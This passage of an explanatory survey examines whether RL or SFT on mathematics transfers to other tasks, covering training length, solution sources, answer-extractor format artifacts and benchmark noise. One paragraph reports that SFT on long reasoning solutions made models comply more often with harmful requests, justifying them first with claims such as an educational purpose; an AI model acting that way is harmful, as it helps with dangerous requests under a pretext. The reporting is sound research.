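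Dividing by the gain in mathematics distorts the index in a second way. The SFT copy without thinking gained the least in mathematics, so its index values are the most extreme, both positive and negative. On non-reasoning tasks it averaged 29.0%, better than the 21.1% for the copy with thinking, yet its index was far lower, at −250.2 compared with −41.2.

Plain percentage points are more informative than the paper's index, and they support its conclusion about this experiment. Without ACPBench, the average score on the other three reasoning tests rose by 9.5 points with RL and by 0.9 with SFT on long thinking, and fell by 0.9 with SFT without thinking.

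### Whose solutions does the model learn from?

During RL, a model learns from solutions it has written itself, which researchers call on-policy training. The SFT copies learned off-policy, from another model's solutions. Huan and colleagues measured how far each kind of training had moved the model by checking where the starting model would have ranked each token in the trained copies' answers among its own choices. The average shift in rank was 0.98 places for the RL copy and 10.6 for the SFT copy without thinking. When they asked for an email resigning from a job, 14 tokens in the RL copy's answer had shifted in rank, compared with 158 in an SFT copy's answer, many of them words like "wait" and "maybe" that are typical of mathematical thinking.

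A model that training has changed less has probably lost less of its existing ability, but these measurements alone can't show that on-policy training is the cause. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds further controlled experiments and identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the training signal comes from RL or from supervised learning. This changes the claim substantially. If it is right, SFT on a model's own correct solutions should transfer too, and it is wrong to attribute the difference in generalisation to RL versus SFT. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys several methods built on this idea, which replace expert solutions with the model's own correct solutions or with its rewrites of the expert ones.

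The controlled comparison left two other conditions unequal or untested. The SFT copies made only one and a half passes through their data. RL also generated about 1.1 million solutions (140 updates, each with 16 solutions to each of 512 problems), while each SFT copy read about 70,000. The two studies from 2026 address these conditions in turn.

### Eight passes instead of one

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the weak transfer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass over 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. The model improved a great deal at mathematics but little at coding and science, and it got worse at following instructions.

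They then ran the training for eight passes. On several tests outside mathematics, scores first fell and then recovered, ending above the starting model's. Over the same period, answers grew much longer and then shorter. Early checkpoints kept exploring unproductive paths, and scores were often lowest when answers were longest. Later checkpoints got more answers right. The model seems to pick up the length of the long solutions before it can use that length well.

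Ren and colleagues compared three training schedules of 640 updates each to test whether repetition or the number of updates made the difference. The runs in the two middle score columns below trained on the same number of solutions in total. The run in the last column used larger batches and trained on eight times as many.

| Test | Starting model (%) | 20,480 problems, one pass (%) | About 2,500 problems, eight passes (%) | 20,480 problems, eight passes (%) |
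|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 48.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 46.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 68.9 |

Training on a small dataset eight times worked much better than training on a large one once. It also reduced instruction following less. Anyone who stopped after one pass would have underestimated how well this training transfers.

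After 16 passes at a high learning rate that never decreased, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics. Too much SFT can therefore look like a failure to generalise, and so can too little. The SFT copy in the card and navigation tasks may have been trained too much, and Huan and colleagues may have trained their copies of Qwen3-14B-Base too little.

The main experiments show that SFT can transfer, but not that it matches RL, because they include no copy of the model trained with RL. The two laboratories' results are hard to compare, even though both started from Qwen3-14B-Base. On LiveCodeBench, eight passes of SFT gained 17.6 points, while RL gained 10.9 in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. But the two groups' scores for the starting model on that test differ by 7.8 points, more than the 6.7-point difference between the gains.

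### Solutions, puzzles and the cost in safety

The training data made a large difference even when the length of training was fixed at eight passes. Ren and colleagues compared four training sets on Qwen3-14B-Base. One kept only the final summary of each long solution. Another, the low-quality set, used solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. A third contained only long solutions to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the section on recombined problems, and no conventional mathematics problems.

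| Training data | MATH-500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long solutions | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, summaries only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long solutions | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

SFT on the NuminaMath solutions lowered every score in the table, even the mathematics score. An experiment that used only these solutions would have produced strong evidence against SFT, although the solutions caused the drop.

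The more surprising gain came from training on Countdown solutions, which raised the model's GPQA score by 8.9 points even though the puzzle can't have taught it any graduate science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned ways of working, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. The training may also have brought out habits that Qwen3 had already acquired in pretraining, as RL on logic puzzles seemed to do for mathematics. The result for InternLM2.5-20B, a model from another family, fits this second explanation, since training on the same puzzle solutions raised its MATH-500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

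Transfer also depended on the model. After training on the long mathematics solutions, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 13.3 points on MATH-500 and the 14B model gained 17.3. In coding, the 8B model gained only 1.9 points, while the 14B model gained 17.6. Weaker models tended to write long answers but gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. The number of parameters doesn't fully explain the difference, since InternLM2.5-20B is larger than either Qwen model but lost 4.2 points on IFEval. The survey by Yu and colleagues reports disagreement over whether longer solutions are always better to learn from. One view is that the best length grows with the difficulty of the task and shrinks as the model gets stronger.

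Training on long solutions improved reasoning, but it also made models comply more often with harmful requests. In their reasoning, the models would give a justification, such as an educational purpose, before the harmful answer. Training on summaries only reduced safety much less, so the loss seems to come from the long reasoning and not from the mathematics. A comparison restricted to mathematics, coding and science would have missed it. The results of Kini and colleagues suggest that RL may also reduce safety, but they used a different test, so the two results don't show which method reduces it more.

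### Eight solutions per problem instead of one

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined the other condition that differed between RL and SFT, the number of solutions per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 competition problems. In RL, the model generated eight rollouts for each problem, while the usual SFT data contained one correct solution. RL raised the average score on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8.

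They took the SFT solutions from two sources. One was Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The other was the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had just been through RL. They increased the SFT data in three steps:

- In the first step, the data had one correct solution for each problem that the model had solved at least once during RL, about 10,000 in all. Transfer was better than with the usual data, although there were fewer examples.
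- Next, each problem had as many correct solutions as RL had produced for it, about 39,600 in all. This brought SFT close to RL.
- Finally, they added about 98,600 wrong solutions, so that SFT saw as many rollouts as RL had. SFT on solutions from the RL-trained copy then scored 43.7, against RL's 43.8.

Wrong solutions may, surprisingly, help because a solution that goes wrong in its last step can still be worth imitating up to that point. Hou and colleagues asked two language models to grade the reasoning in samples of the wrong solutions. One rated it wholly or mostly correct in 91% of cases, the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones changed the average only from 43.7 to 43.4.

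The source of the solutions mattered as much as their number.

| Source of SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem | As many rollouts as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| 10% RL-trained copy, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Half and half | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 90% RL-trained copy, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| RL-trained copy only | 38.7 | 43.7 |

SFT scored 0.6 points higher than RL when 90% of its solutions came from the RL-trained copy. This is better described as a tie, because the lead is about as large as its standard error, Hou and colleagues trained each model only once, and the winning mixture is the best of several that they scored on the same tests. In a repetition with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6 against RL's 42.5. Some differences in the left-hand column are also hard to interpret because they include implausibly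 low scores on MMLU-Pro.

A tie is still notable for a method that supposedly only memorises. But the solutions that made it possible came mostly from a model already trained with RL. SFT was useful for transferring those solutions, but it didn't produce them. With Qwen3-14B as the only teacher, SFT remained 7 points behind RL even with the same number of rollouts.

That last figure may understate what SFT can do with another model's solutions, because training made only one pass through the data. Ren and colleagues also saw weak transfer after a single pass. The two studies' results on repetition conflict, however. When Hou and colleagues repeated fewer solutions several times, keeping computation constant, scores outside mathematics fell. The results may differ because some solutions are harder to learn than others. A model may need several passes to learn long solutions written by another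 model. It may need few passes when the solutions come from a closely related model, so new solutions would help more than repetition. Neither study tests this directly.

### Rare methods

Training on more solutions to the same problems may help on different problems because it exposes the model to more methods. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution, from factoring to proof by contradiction, and found 138, a few common and most rare. Data with one solution per problem covered 101 methods, and data with eight covered 132. When they removed the rare methods from the training data, the trained model used them less on MMLU-Pro, in 455 cases instead of 550. Training on rare methods therefore affects how often a model uses them, but this check doesn't show how much of the overall gain they explain.

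A theorem in the same paper formalises the idea for a very small model. Suppose each training problem has *K* correct methods, one common and the others rare, and each test problem can be solved by only one of them. For large *K*, SFT succeeds on a test problem if the method it needs makes up at least 1/log *K* of the training solutions. If that share is 1/*K* or less, the SFT-trained model gives the right answer with probability at most one half. RL succeeds whichever method the problem needs.

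RL's advantage in the theorem follows largely from the assumptions. The small model initially treats all methods alike, and its RL training uses the exact expected reward, so it learns from every method, even rare ones. In practice, GRPO learns only from the solutions it generates, so it can miss rare methods. The theorem is therefore better evidence that SFT is weak on limited data than that RL is strong.

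### What survives of the slogan

A practical version of the slogan holds. In all three studies that used both methods from the same starting point, RL with a fairly ordinary recipe improved the average or the task score under distribution shift. SFT did so only when it used enough suitable solutions and ran for a well-chosen length of time. Someone with a reliable way to check answers and a model that sometimes gets them right has good reason to expect fewer side effects from RL than from a quick round of SFT on another model's solutions.

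The evidence contradicts the stronger claim that SFT memorises by its nature. Longer training on good solutions produced large gains in coding and science, and SFT on the right mixture matched RL. RL doesn't always generalise either, as the earlier results on shortest paths and on other subjects show.

The most promising replacement for the slogan is that training does less damage when the solutions resemble what the model would have written anyway, as they automatically do in RL. The results of Hou and colleagues fit this account, since solutions from the RL-trained copy worked far better than those from a stronger but less similar model. The account can't be complete, because the long solutions that Ren and colleagues used also came from another model, and training on them transferred well after eight passes. Testing it properly would take a single experiment that independently varies the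 source of the solutions, their number and the length of training, and compares the results with RL on the same starting model.

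## Can a gain on a shifted test come from the way answers are written?

It can, because a test score counts only the correct answers that a program finds in the model's text. A model can therefore score higher by writing the same answers where the program can find them. Shifted tests are especially vulnerable to this because training on mathematics usually rewards one way of presenting the answer, and the starting model may present its answers differently on other kinds of questions.

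### How a program finds the answer

An answer extractor is a program that finds the final answer in a model's text for marking. Most extractors try a short list of patterns. Researchers often prompt models to put the final answer to a mathematics problem inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it, so many extractors search for the last box. Others search for "the answer is" or a line beginning "Answer:". If the extractor finds no usable answer, the response normally counts as wrong.

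*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from the science test ARC-Challenge, where a question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ends its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained with RL on mathematics ends with "Anna's average speed is \boxed{B}." Both answers are correct, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers credits only the second.

Lyu prompted both models to answer 500 ARC-Challenge questions with the letter in a box, then graded the same outputs with five extractors. Four came from public code, and Lyu wrote the fifth.

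| Extractor | Where it searches | Gain from RL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | the last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last box | +30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | the last box, then phrases and letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line "Answer: X" | −1.8 |
| Lyu's own | a box or a plainly stated letter | +9.8 |

The small loss with simple-evals occurs because its own prompt specifies an "Answer:" line and Lyu's didn't. Depending on the extractor, RL therefore seems to have helped enormously, a little or not at all.

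### Splitting the gain

Lyu's extractor applies the same rules to both models. It accepts a letter in a box, a letter alone on a line, or a letter introduced by a set phrase such as "the answer is" or "option". If it finds none of these, it counts the answer as wrong. It never drops a question, because leaving out hard questions would raise the measured accuracy.

Let *h* be an extractor from public code and *f* the fixed one that Lyu wrote, and let acc be the accuracy that an extractor gives a model. Then

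reported gain = acc(RL model, *h*) − acc(starting model, *h*)

fixed-extractor gain = acc(RL model, *f*) − acc(starting model, *f*)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

For the box-only extractors on ARC-Challenge, the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8 / 30.6, or 68%.

The remaining 9.8-point gain probably still overstates the improvement. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the starting model's outputs, compared with 7 of the RL model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct answer, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. Counting those 43 answers would raise the starting model's score by 8.6 points. When other language models read the answers to 80 of the questions, they judged both models correct 90% of the time. RL may therefore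 have barely improved the answers on this test.

### Most of the gain was format

Lyu tested seven pairs of starting and RL models, each with two prompts, one that asked for the answer in a box and one that didn't specify a format. The main result covers three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. It includes a comparison only if the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor found answers in at least half of each model's outputs, at similar rates for both models. That left 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models.

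The average reported gain across them was 22.5 points, which fell to 4.0 with the fixed extractor. Lyu pooled the format shares by dividing the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains (849.2 / 1,032.8), which gives 82%. The 95% interval, 77% to 87%, accounts only for the choice of questions, not the choice of models.

The difference came from how often the models boxed their answers. Among outputs outside mathematics in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the starting models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the RL models'. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both groups used a box at least 96% of the time, and the box-only extractors gave almost the same gain as the fixed one. An extractor can therefore measure a gain correctly on matched mathematics problems but greatly exaggerate it on shifted problems, making the method seem to transfer better than it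 does. Lyu had too few usable comparisons of other kinds to tell whether the change of subject or the multiple-choice format was responsible.

The format share of 82% depends on an extractor that Lyu wrote, so Lyu also had two language models read 2,720 of the responses, with a third to settle disagreements. The models were given the question and the response, but not the correct answer or the name of the model that wrote the response. With their readings, the format share was 77%. Their readings matched the fixed extractor's in 98.6% of the cases where it found a letter. The share was lower mainly because the readings also included answers that the extractor had missed, and those were correct more often for the RL models. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has checked the readings.

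Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowered the share to 75%. The choice of extractor made a bigger difference. The share was 85% and 83% with the two box-only extractors, but 56% with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also searches the text.

### Asking for the box

If the problem is that starting models don't use a box, asking for one should help. It helped only slightly, with a format share of 79% when the prompt asked for a box and 86% when it didn't.

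A third prompt, from a pilot experiment, gave a very different result. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, the share was 31% with this prompt, compared with 88% and 86% with the other two. The fixed extractor still found a gain of 12.4 points. To see where that gain came from, it helps to write the score as a product:

score = share of outputs with a readable answer × accuracy among those answers

The starting model gave a readable answer 54.8% of the time, and 55.8% of those answers were correct, for an overall accuracy of 30.6%. For the RL model, the figures were 75.8% and 56.7%, for an overall accuracy of 43.0%. Accuracy among readable answers was almost the same, so nearly all of the gain came from stating an answer more often. The formulas above don't count this as format gain, although it needn't involve better reasoning either. The format share can therefore be low even when the answers themselves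 have improved little.

### Larger models and other families

The result did not hold for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B before and after RL with the DAPO algorithm. The pair's format share over nine comparisons was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating these outputs, Lyu stated that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B starting model used one in 99.2% of its outputs, compared with 42.2% for the starting models in the four smaller pairs. RL therefore had little room to improve the 32B model's format. But one pair isn't enough to tell whether size, the training recipe or the starting model made the difference.

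The near-zero share also depends partly on luck. Seven of the nine comparisons used the prompt that didn't ask for a box. With that prompt, the MATH extractor could read at most 3% of the starting model's outputs and 12% to 19% of the RL model's. It gave gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points based on those few boxed answers. The fixed extractor could read most of the outputs and gave gains of 10.4 to 12.8 points. The two sets of gains are similar in size but come from different answers. The improvement looks real, but only the fixed extractor's results are good evidence of it.

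Training can also move answers to places where an extractor misses them, so a loss on a shifted test needs the same check as a gain. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions, the RL model scored 19 points below its starting model with the fixed extractor. Among the answers that could be extracted, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after. On the same outputs, the measured change ranged from −19 to +5 points across the four public extractors.

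### How far the 82% applies

All four pairs come from one research group's SimpleRL releases, and the three based on Qwen models supply 98.5% of the total reported gain. Lyu chose the prompts and used extractors that look for a boxed answer first, even on tests whose developers don't use such extractors. Those extractors account for almost all of the gain. The 82% is therefore good evidence that the error can be very large, but it doesn't estimate the error in any published result.

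For example, the SimpleRL-Zoo developers report that RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score by 18.6 points, from 38.0% to 56.6%. On Lyu's outputs for the same model before and after RL, the gain is 3 to 4 points with the fixed extractor and 22 to 32 points with one that reads only boxed answers. With the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, the score falls by about 12 points. The developers used different prompts and settings from Lyu's, so finding how much of their gain comes from the way answers are written would require their outputs.

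The same kind of error could arise in many other papers. Lyu examined 18 recent releases, which contained 17 sets of multiple-choice results from outside the training subject. At least 13 of the 17 came from answers extracted from generated text. One came from comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options, which needs no extractor. The releases give no scoring method for the other three.

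### Scores at or below chance

Readers of a published table usually can't rescore the outputs, but the starting model's score may reveal a problem. On a multiple-choice test, a model that guesses at random will score about one divided by the number of options. A score well below that usually means that the extractor couldn't read many of the answers, or that the model often stopped before giving one.

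Hou and colleagues' comparison of RL and SFT contains several such scores. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so guessing gives about 10%. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, with one solution per problem for the SFT versions.

| Version | MMLU-Pro (%) | MMLU-Pro+ (%) | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2 | 21.0 | 33.8 |
| After RL | 45.7 | 31.8 | 43.8 |
| After SFT on the RL-trained copy's solutions | 19.4 | 13.8 | 38.7 |
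| After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 1.1 | 0.8 | 34.9 |

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from the model's developers, reports a score of 45.0% on MMLU-Pro for the same starting model. RL appears to have added 36.5 points, but the trained model scored only about as high as the developers reported for the starting model. The two evaluations differ, so the true gain may not be the 0.7-point difference between those scores, but 36.5 points is not a credible measure of better reasoning.

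According to the appendix, the general tests used the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a public testing program, with its default chat template. The appendix doesn't explain the low scores, but Lyu checked the program's code and found that its standard versions of MMLU-Pro and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) extract answers from generated text. The most likely explanation is therefore that the extractor failed to read many of the answers. If 45% of the readable answers were correct, a score of 9.2% would mean that the extractor could read only about a fifth of the outputs, and a score of 1.1% only about one in forty.

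These scores affect the paper's main comparison. The model's average score is 8.9 points higher after RL than after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, but MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ account for about 70% of that difference. On the other ten tests, the average difference is 3.0 points. MMLU-Pro and BBH account for 57% of RL's gain over the starting model, which scored just 10.9% on BBH. The average gain on the other ten tests is 5.1 points.

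Format could also explain part of SFT's large improvement with more solutions. The appendix scores for individual tests come from training on one solution per problem, so they can't show whether the extra solutions improved the answers or made more of them readable.

A score close to chance is harder to interpret, because a weak model may really be guessing. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions based on about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Another model graded each answer against a checklist. The score rose from 25.22% to 33.93% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, and from 24.24% to 32.32% on its harder Diamond subset. Gains in mathematics were much smaller, at 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH.

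Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that the training particularly helps scientific reasoning. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from the model's developers, reports that the instruction-tuned 8B model scores 32.8% on GPQA when it reasons before answering, only about a point below the score after training. The starting model may therefore have been able to answer more questions correctly than its near-chance score suggests, and training may have helped it present its answers.

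The evidence for this is weaker on GPQA than on MMLU-Pro. The paper describes the GPQA scoring only as the standard multiple-choice protocol, which could mean extracting a letter or comparing the probabilities of the options. If the probabilities were compared, extraction errors can't explain the starting model's lower score, though it may still have scored lower because it had no chance to reason first. Publishing the outputs or the scoring code would settle the question.

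Official scores can also help reveal problems on tests without answer options, which have no chance level for comparison. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in seven popular papers on RL with official or standardised scores, and found that most of the papers had understated them. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the starting model's official or standardised score. The likely causes included answer format and extraction, sampling settings and limits on output length. But a better evaluation might raise the trained models' scores too, so the essay casts doubt on the reported gains without measuring their true size.

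### Is a better format a useful gain?

A program that passes a model's answer to a spreadsheet or another tool needs to find that answer in an agreed place. If the prompt asks for the answer in a box and the starting model doesn't put it there, learning to do so is a real improvement in following instructions, but it shouldn't count as evidence that mathematical reasoning has carried over to science.

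The improvement may also be possible without training. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with a reward that required the answer after four hash signs. With a strict extractor, which accepted only that form, the score rose from 11.1% before training to 75.4% after, a gain of 64.3 points. With a lenient extractor, which took the last number in the text when that form was missing, the gain was 4.6 points. Rewording the prompt alone raised the model's strict score before training to 54.4%.

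Chang and colleagues also had people judge a sample of the answers. By their judgments, the gain in correct answers was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how unclear cases are counted, and the uncertainty is large enough to include no gain. This was a matched test, so format gains are not limited to shifted tests. When the reward required a correct answer but not the hash signs, the average strict gain over three training runs fell from 62.7 points to 7.3.

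A model that learns one format may also become worse at using others. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to put its answers in a box and then asked it to use the hash signs. Before training, it followed that request 95.45% of the time. In four of five runs, the rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and almost every answer that lacked the hash signs had a box instead. In the fifth run, the rate rose by 2.5 points. Two other wordings of the request gave the same pattern. A test that asked only for a box would not have shown the drop in any of the four runs.

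SFT can create the same kind of habit. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on 7,377 solutions that were identical except for the marker before the final answer. Each copy then did better with the marker it had trained on. But formats don't always conflict this way. OLMo-2-7B already followed requests for JSON and XML more than 97% of the time, and training on one barely affected its use of the other.

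A model can also use the right format but report the wrong answer in it. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to use hash signs answered 500 MATH problems. In 67 responses, it put the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash signs. In one case, it correctly worked out −50 but then reported 50.

A gain that comes from answer format should count as better instruction following if the prompt asks for that format and the model still follows requests for other formats. A gain should count as better reasoning only if it remains when the starting model also gets help with the format. Chandak and colleagues suggest giving that help by including a few worked examples in the starting model's prompt, which requires no extra training.

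*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* uses RL to give every model practice before the test, much as the train-before-test experiments did with fine-tuning. The first stage teaches the format with a single problem, and the second rewards the model's most common answer to each test problem. After this practice, most of the gap between the starting models and their fine-tuned versions disappeared on reasoning tests. This suggests that the starting models could reach similar scores with little extra training and without being given the correct answers to the test problems. It doesn't prove that the original gains came only from format, because the second stage may teach more than that.

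## How large must a difference be before it counts?

On an 80-problem test, a gain usually has to reach between 5 and 11 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation, even when both models answer the same problems. On a single 30-problem AIME exam, it has to be larger. Showing that a gain is larger on in-distribution problems than on out-of-distribution ones takes more data than showing either gain alone.

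### Three sources of noise

If researchers repeated an experiment, the score would change for three reasons. They would draw different problems from the source. The model would answer the same problem differently, because it normally picks its tokens partly at random. And training with a different random seed (the number that determines random choices such as the order of the data) would produce a slightly different model.

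The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from its long-run average. If a model answers each of *n* problems once and gets a share *p* right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% accuracy, that is 5.6 points on 80 problems and 9.1 points on 30. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on a 30-problem AIME set is compatible with a true accuracy from about 32% to 68%.

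Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this error into two parts:

variance of the score = (*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

*V* measures how much the model's success rate differs from problem to problem, *W* is the average variance of its answers to a single problem, and *K* is the number of answers per problem. Repeated answering shrinks only the part with *W*. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes *V* 1/12 and *W* 1/6. The standard errors, in points, are then:

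| Problems | One answer each | Ten answers each | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 80 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The last column is the error from the choice of problems, which only more problems can reduce. The table leaves out noise from the training run. Researchers have to train the model again to remove that noise, because more problems or more answers won't remove it.

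When a shifted test includes several versions of each problem, its standard error should account for the repetition, because the versions are not independent. MGSM, for example, has 250 school problems, each in ten languages. When Miller accounted for the repetition, the standard error almost doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

### Marking both models on the same problems

If the starting model and the trained model were each tested on a different set of 80 problems, the standard error of the gain would be √(5.6² + 5.6²), or 7.9 points. When both are tested on the same 80 problems, an unusually easy or hard set affects both scores, so much of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

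Suppose that, out of 80 problems, the trained model solves 9 that the starting model misses, the starting model solves 7 that the trained model misses, and the two models agree on the other 64. The gain is two problems, or 2.5 points. Only the 16 disagreements add noise, so the standard error is about √16/80, or 5.0 points, which is twice the gain.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in this way. With one answer per problem, the standard error of a paired gain was usually close to that of a single score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level from 11 points to 8. Also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

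Miller also estimates that a test needs 969 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but the correct value is 1/12, which lowers the estimate to about 730 problems. Both figures assume that the model's answers add no noise. With one sampled answer per problem and Miller's other assumptions, the test would need about 3,600.

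### Twenty runs of the same model

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) scored nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. A single model's score varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, a 40-problem competition test. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

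Changing the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable tokens, also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes improbable tokens, moved them by up to 8. The same model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Two evaluation programs gave identical scores for one model, but scored another at 22.2% and 17.7%.

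Most of these effects should cancel if researchers run both models under the same settings. But they can produce a false gain if researchers copy the starting model's score from another paper. Open-RS, a set of small models trained with RL, was reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran these models and their starting model under the same settings and found no significant improvement.

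### Training the same model again

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the training seed. On 1,000 problems, the three copies scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Each copy always output its most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the spread. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. The weakest copy left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, versus 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its lower score.

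A significance test on the problems does not account for variation between training seeds. Wang found that two copies of a model that differ only in their training seed can have significantly different scores. The test may therefore show correctly that one trained model beats another, even though the difference comes from a lucky seed and not from the method.

Reliable comparisons of small gains can therefore take many training runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across training runs, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs of each method, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes about 99. Measuring a gain over a fixed starting model takes about half as many runs of the method, because only the method's scores vary.

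Many experiments are less noisy than that. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a new RL method beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points with each of three seeds, at two model sizes. Those scores average six mathematics tests and 32 answers per problem, and they varied between seeds by only about half a point. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) gives a less stable result for another variant of GRPO. With one attempt per AIME problem, its advantage was −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points across three seeds, and the +1.0 came from the seed used in the main experiment. With 256 attempts per problem, the variant led with every seed, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, so the three seeds support the claim of a gain with 256 attempts but undermine the claim of a gain with one.

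### Gains at five distances

The semantic-distance test by Chen and colleagues, who also proposed the Oracle Performance Gap, illustrates this arithmetic. They trained each model on 2,000 problems with similar meanings, then tested it on 80 problems from each of five equally large groups at increasing semantic distances. The table shows the gains in points.

| Model | Nearest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
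|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow set of problems can harm performance on distant ones, but the 7B model's loss of 2.50 points equals two problems out of 80, and the 3B model's loss equals three.

The paper gives no error bars for these gains and no starting scores for the five groups, so readers have to estimate how precise the gains are. Some of the gains are not multiples of 1.25 points, the value of one problem, so they probably average several answers per problem, as the paper's main results do. Each gain would have a standard error of 2.5 to 3.8 points if there were ten answers per problem, success rates were evenly spread, and the two models' success rates had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9.

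On those assumptions, the 7B model's loss on the farthest problems is at most one standard error from zero, so the true effect could well be zero or a small gain. A test would need roughly 630 to 1,500 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of that size. Chen and colleagues had more than 8,500 in each group to draw from.

The evidence for the downward trend is stronger because it uses all 400 problems. The 7B model's gain falls by about 2.5 points per group, which is two to three standard errors. If distance made no difference and the five gains were independent and equally noisy, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120. The 3B model's gains follow the same order, but this isn't independent confirmation if both models answered the same problems.

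The test therefore supports the claim that, for these trained models, the gain shrinks with distance. It doesn't establish that the gain turns into a loss. It also doesn't show that distance in meaning causes the shrinkage, since the distant problems may also differ in difficulty or in how the answer is requested.

### Comparing two gains

The statement "the gain is larger in-distribution than out-of-distribution" is about the difference between two gains. If the tests use separate problems, the error of that difference combines the errors of both:

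standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Suppose a method gains 8 points on a matched test and 4 on a shifted one, each with a standard error of 3. The gains differ by 4 points, with a standard error of 4.2, so these results don't show that the method helps less on the shifted test, even though only the matched gain is statistically significant.

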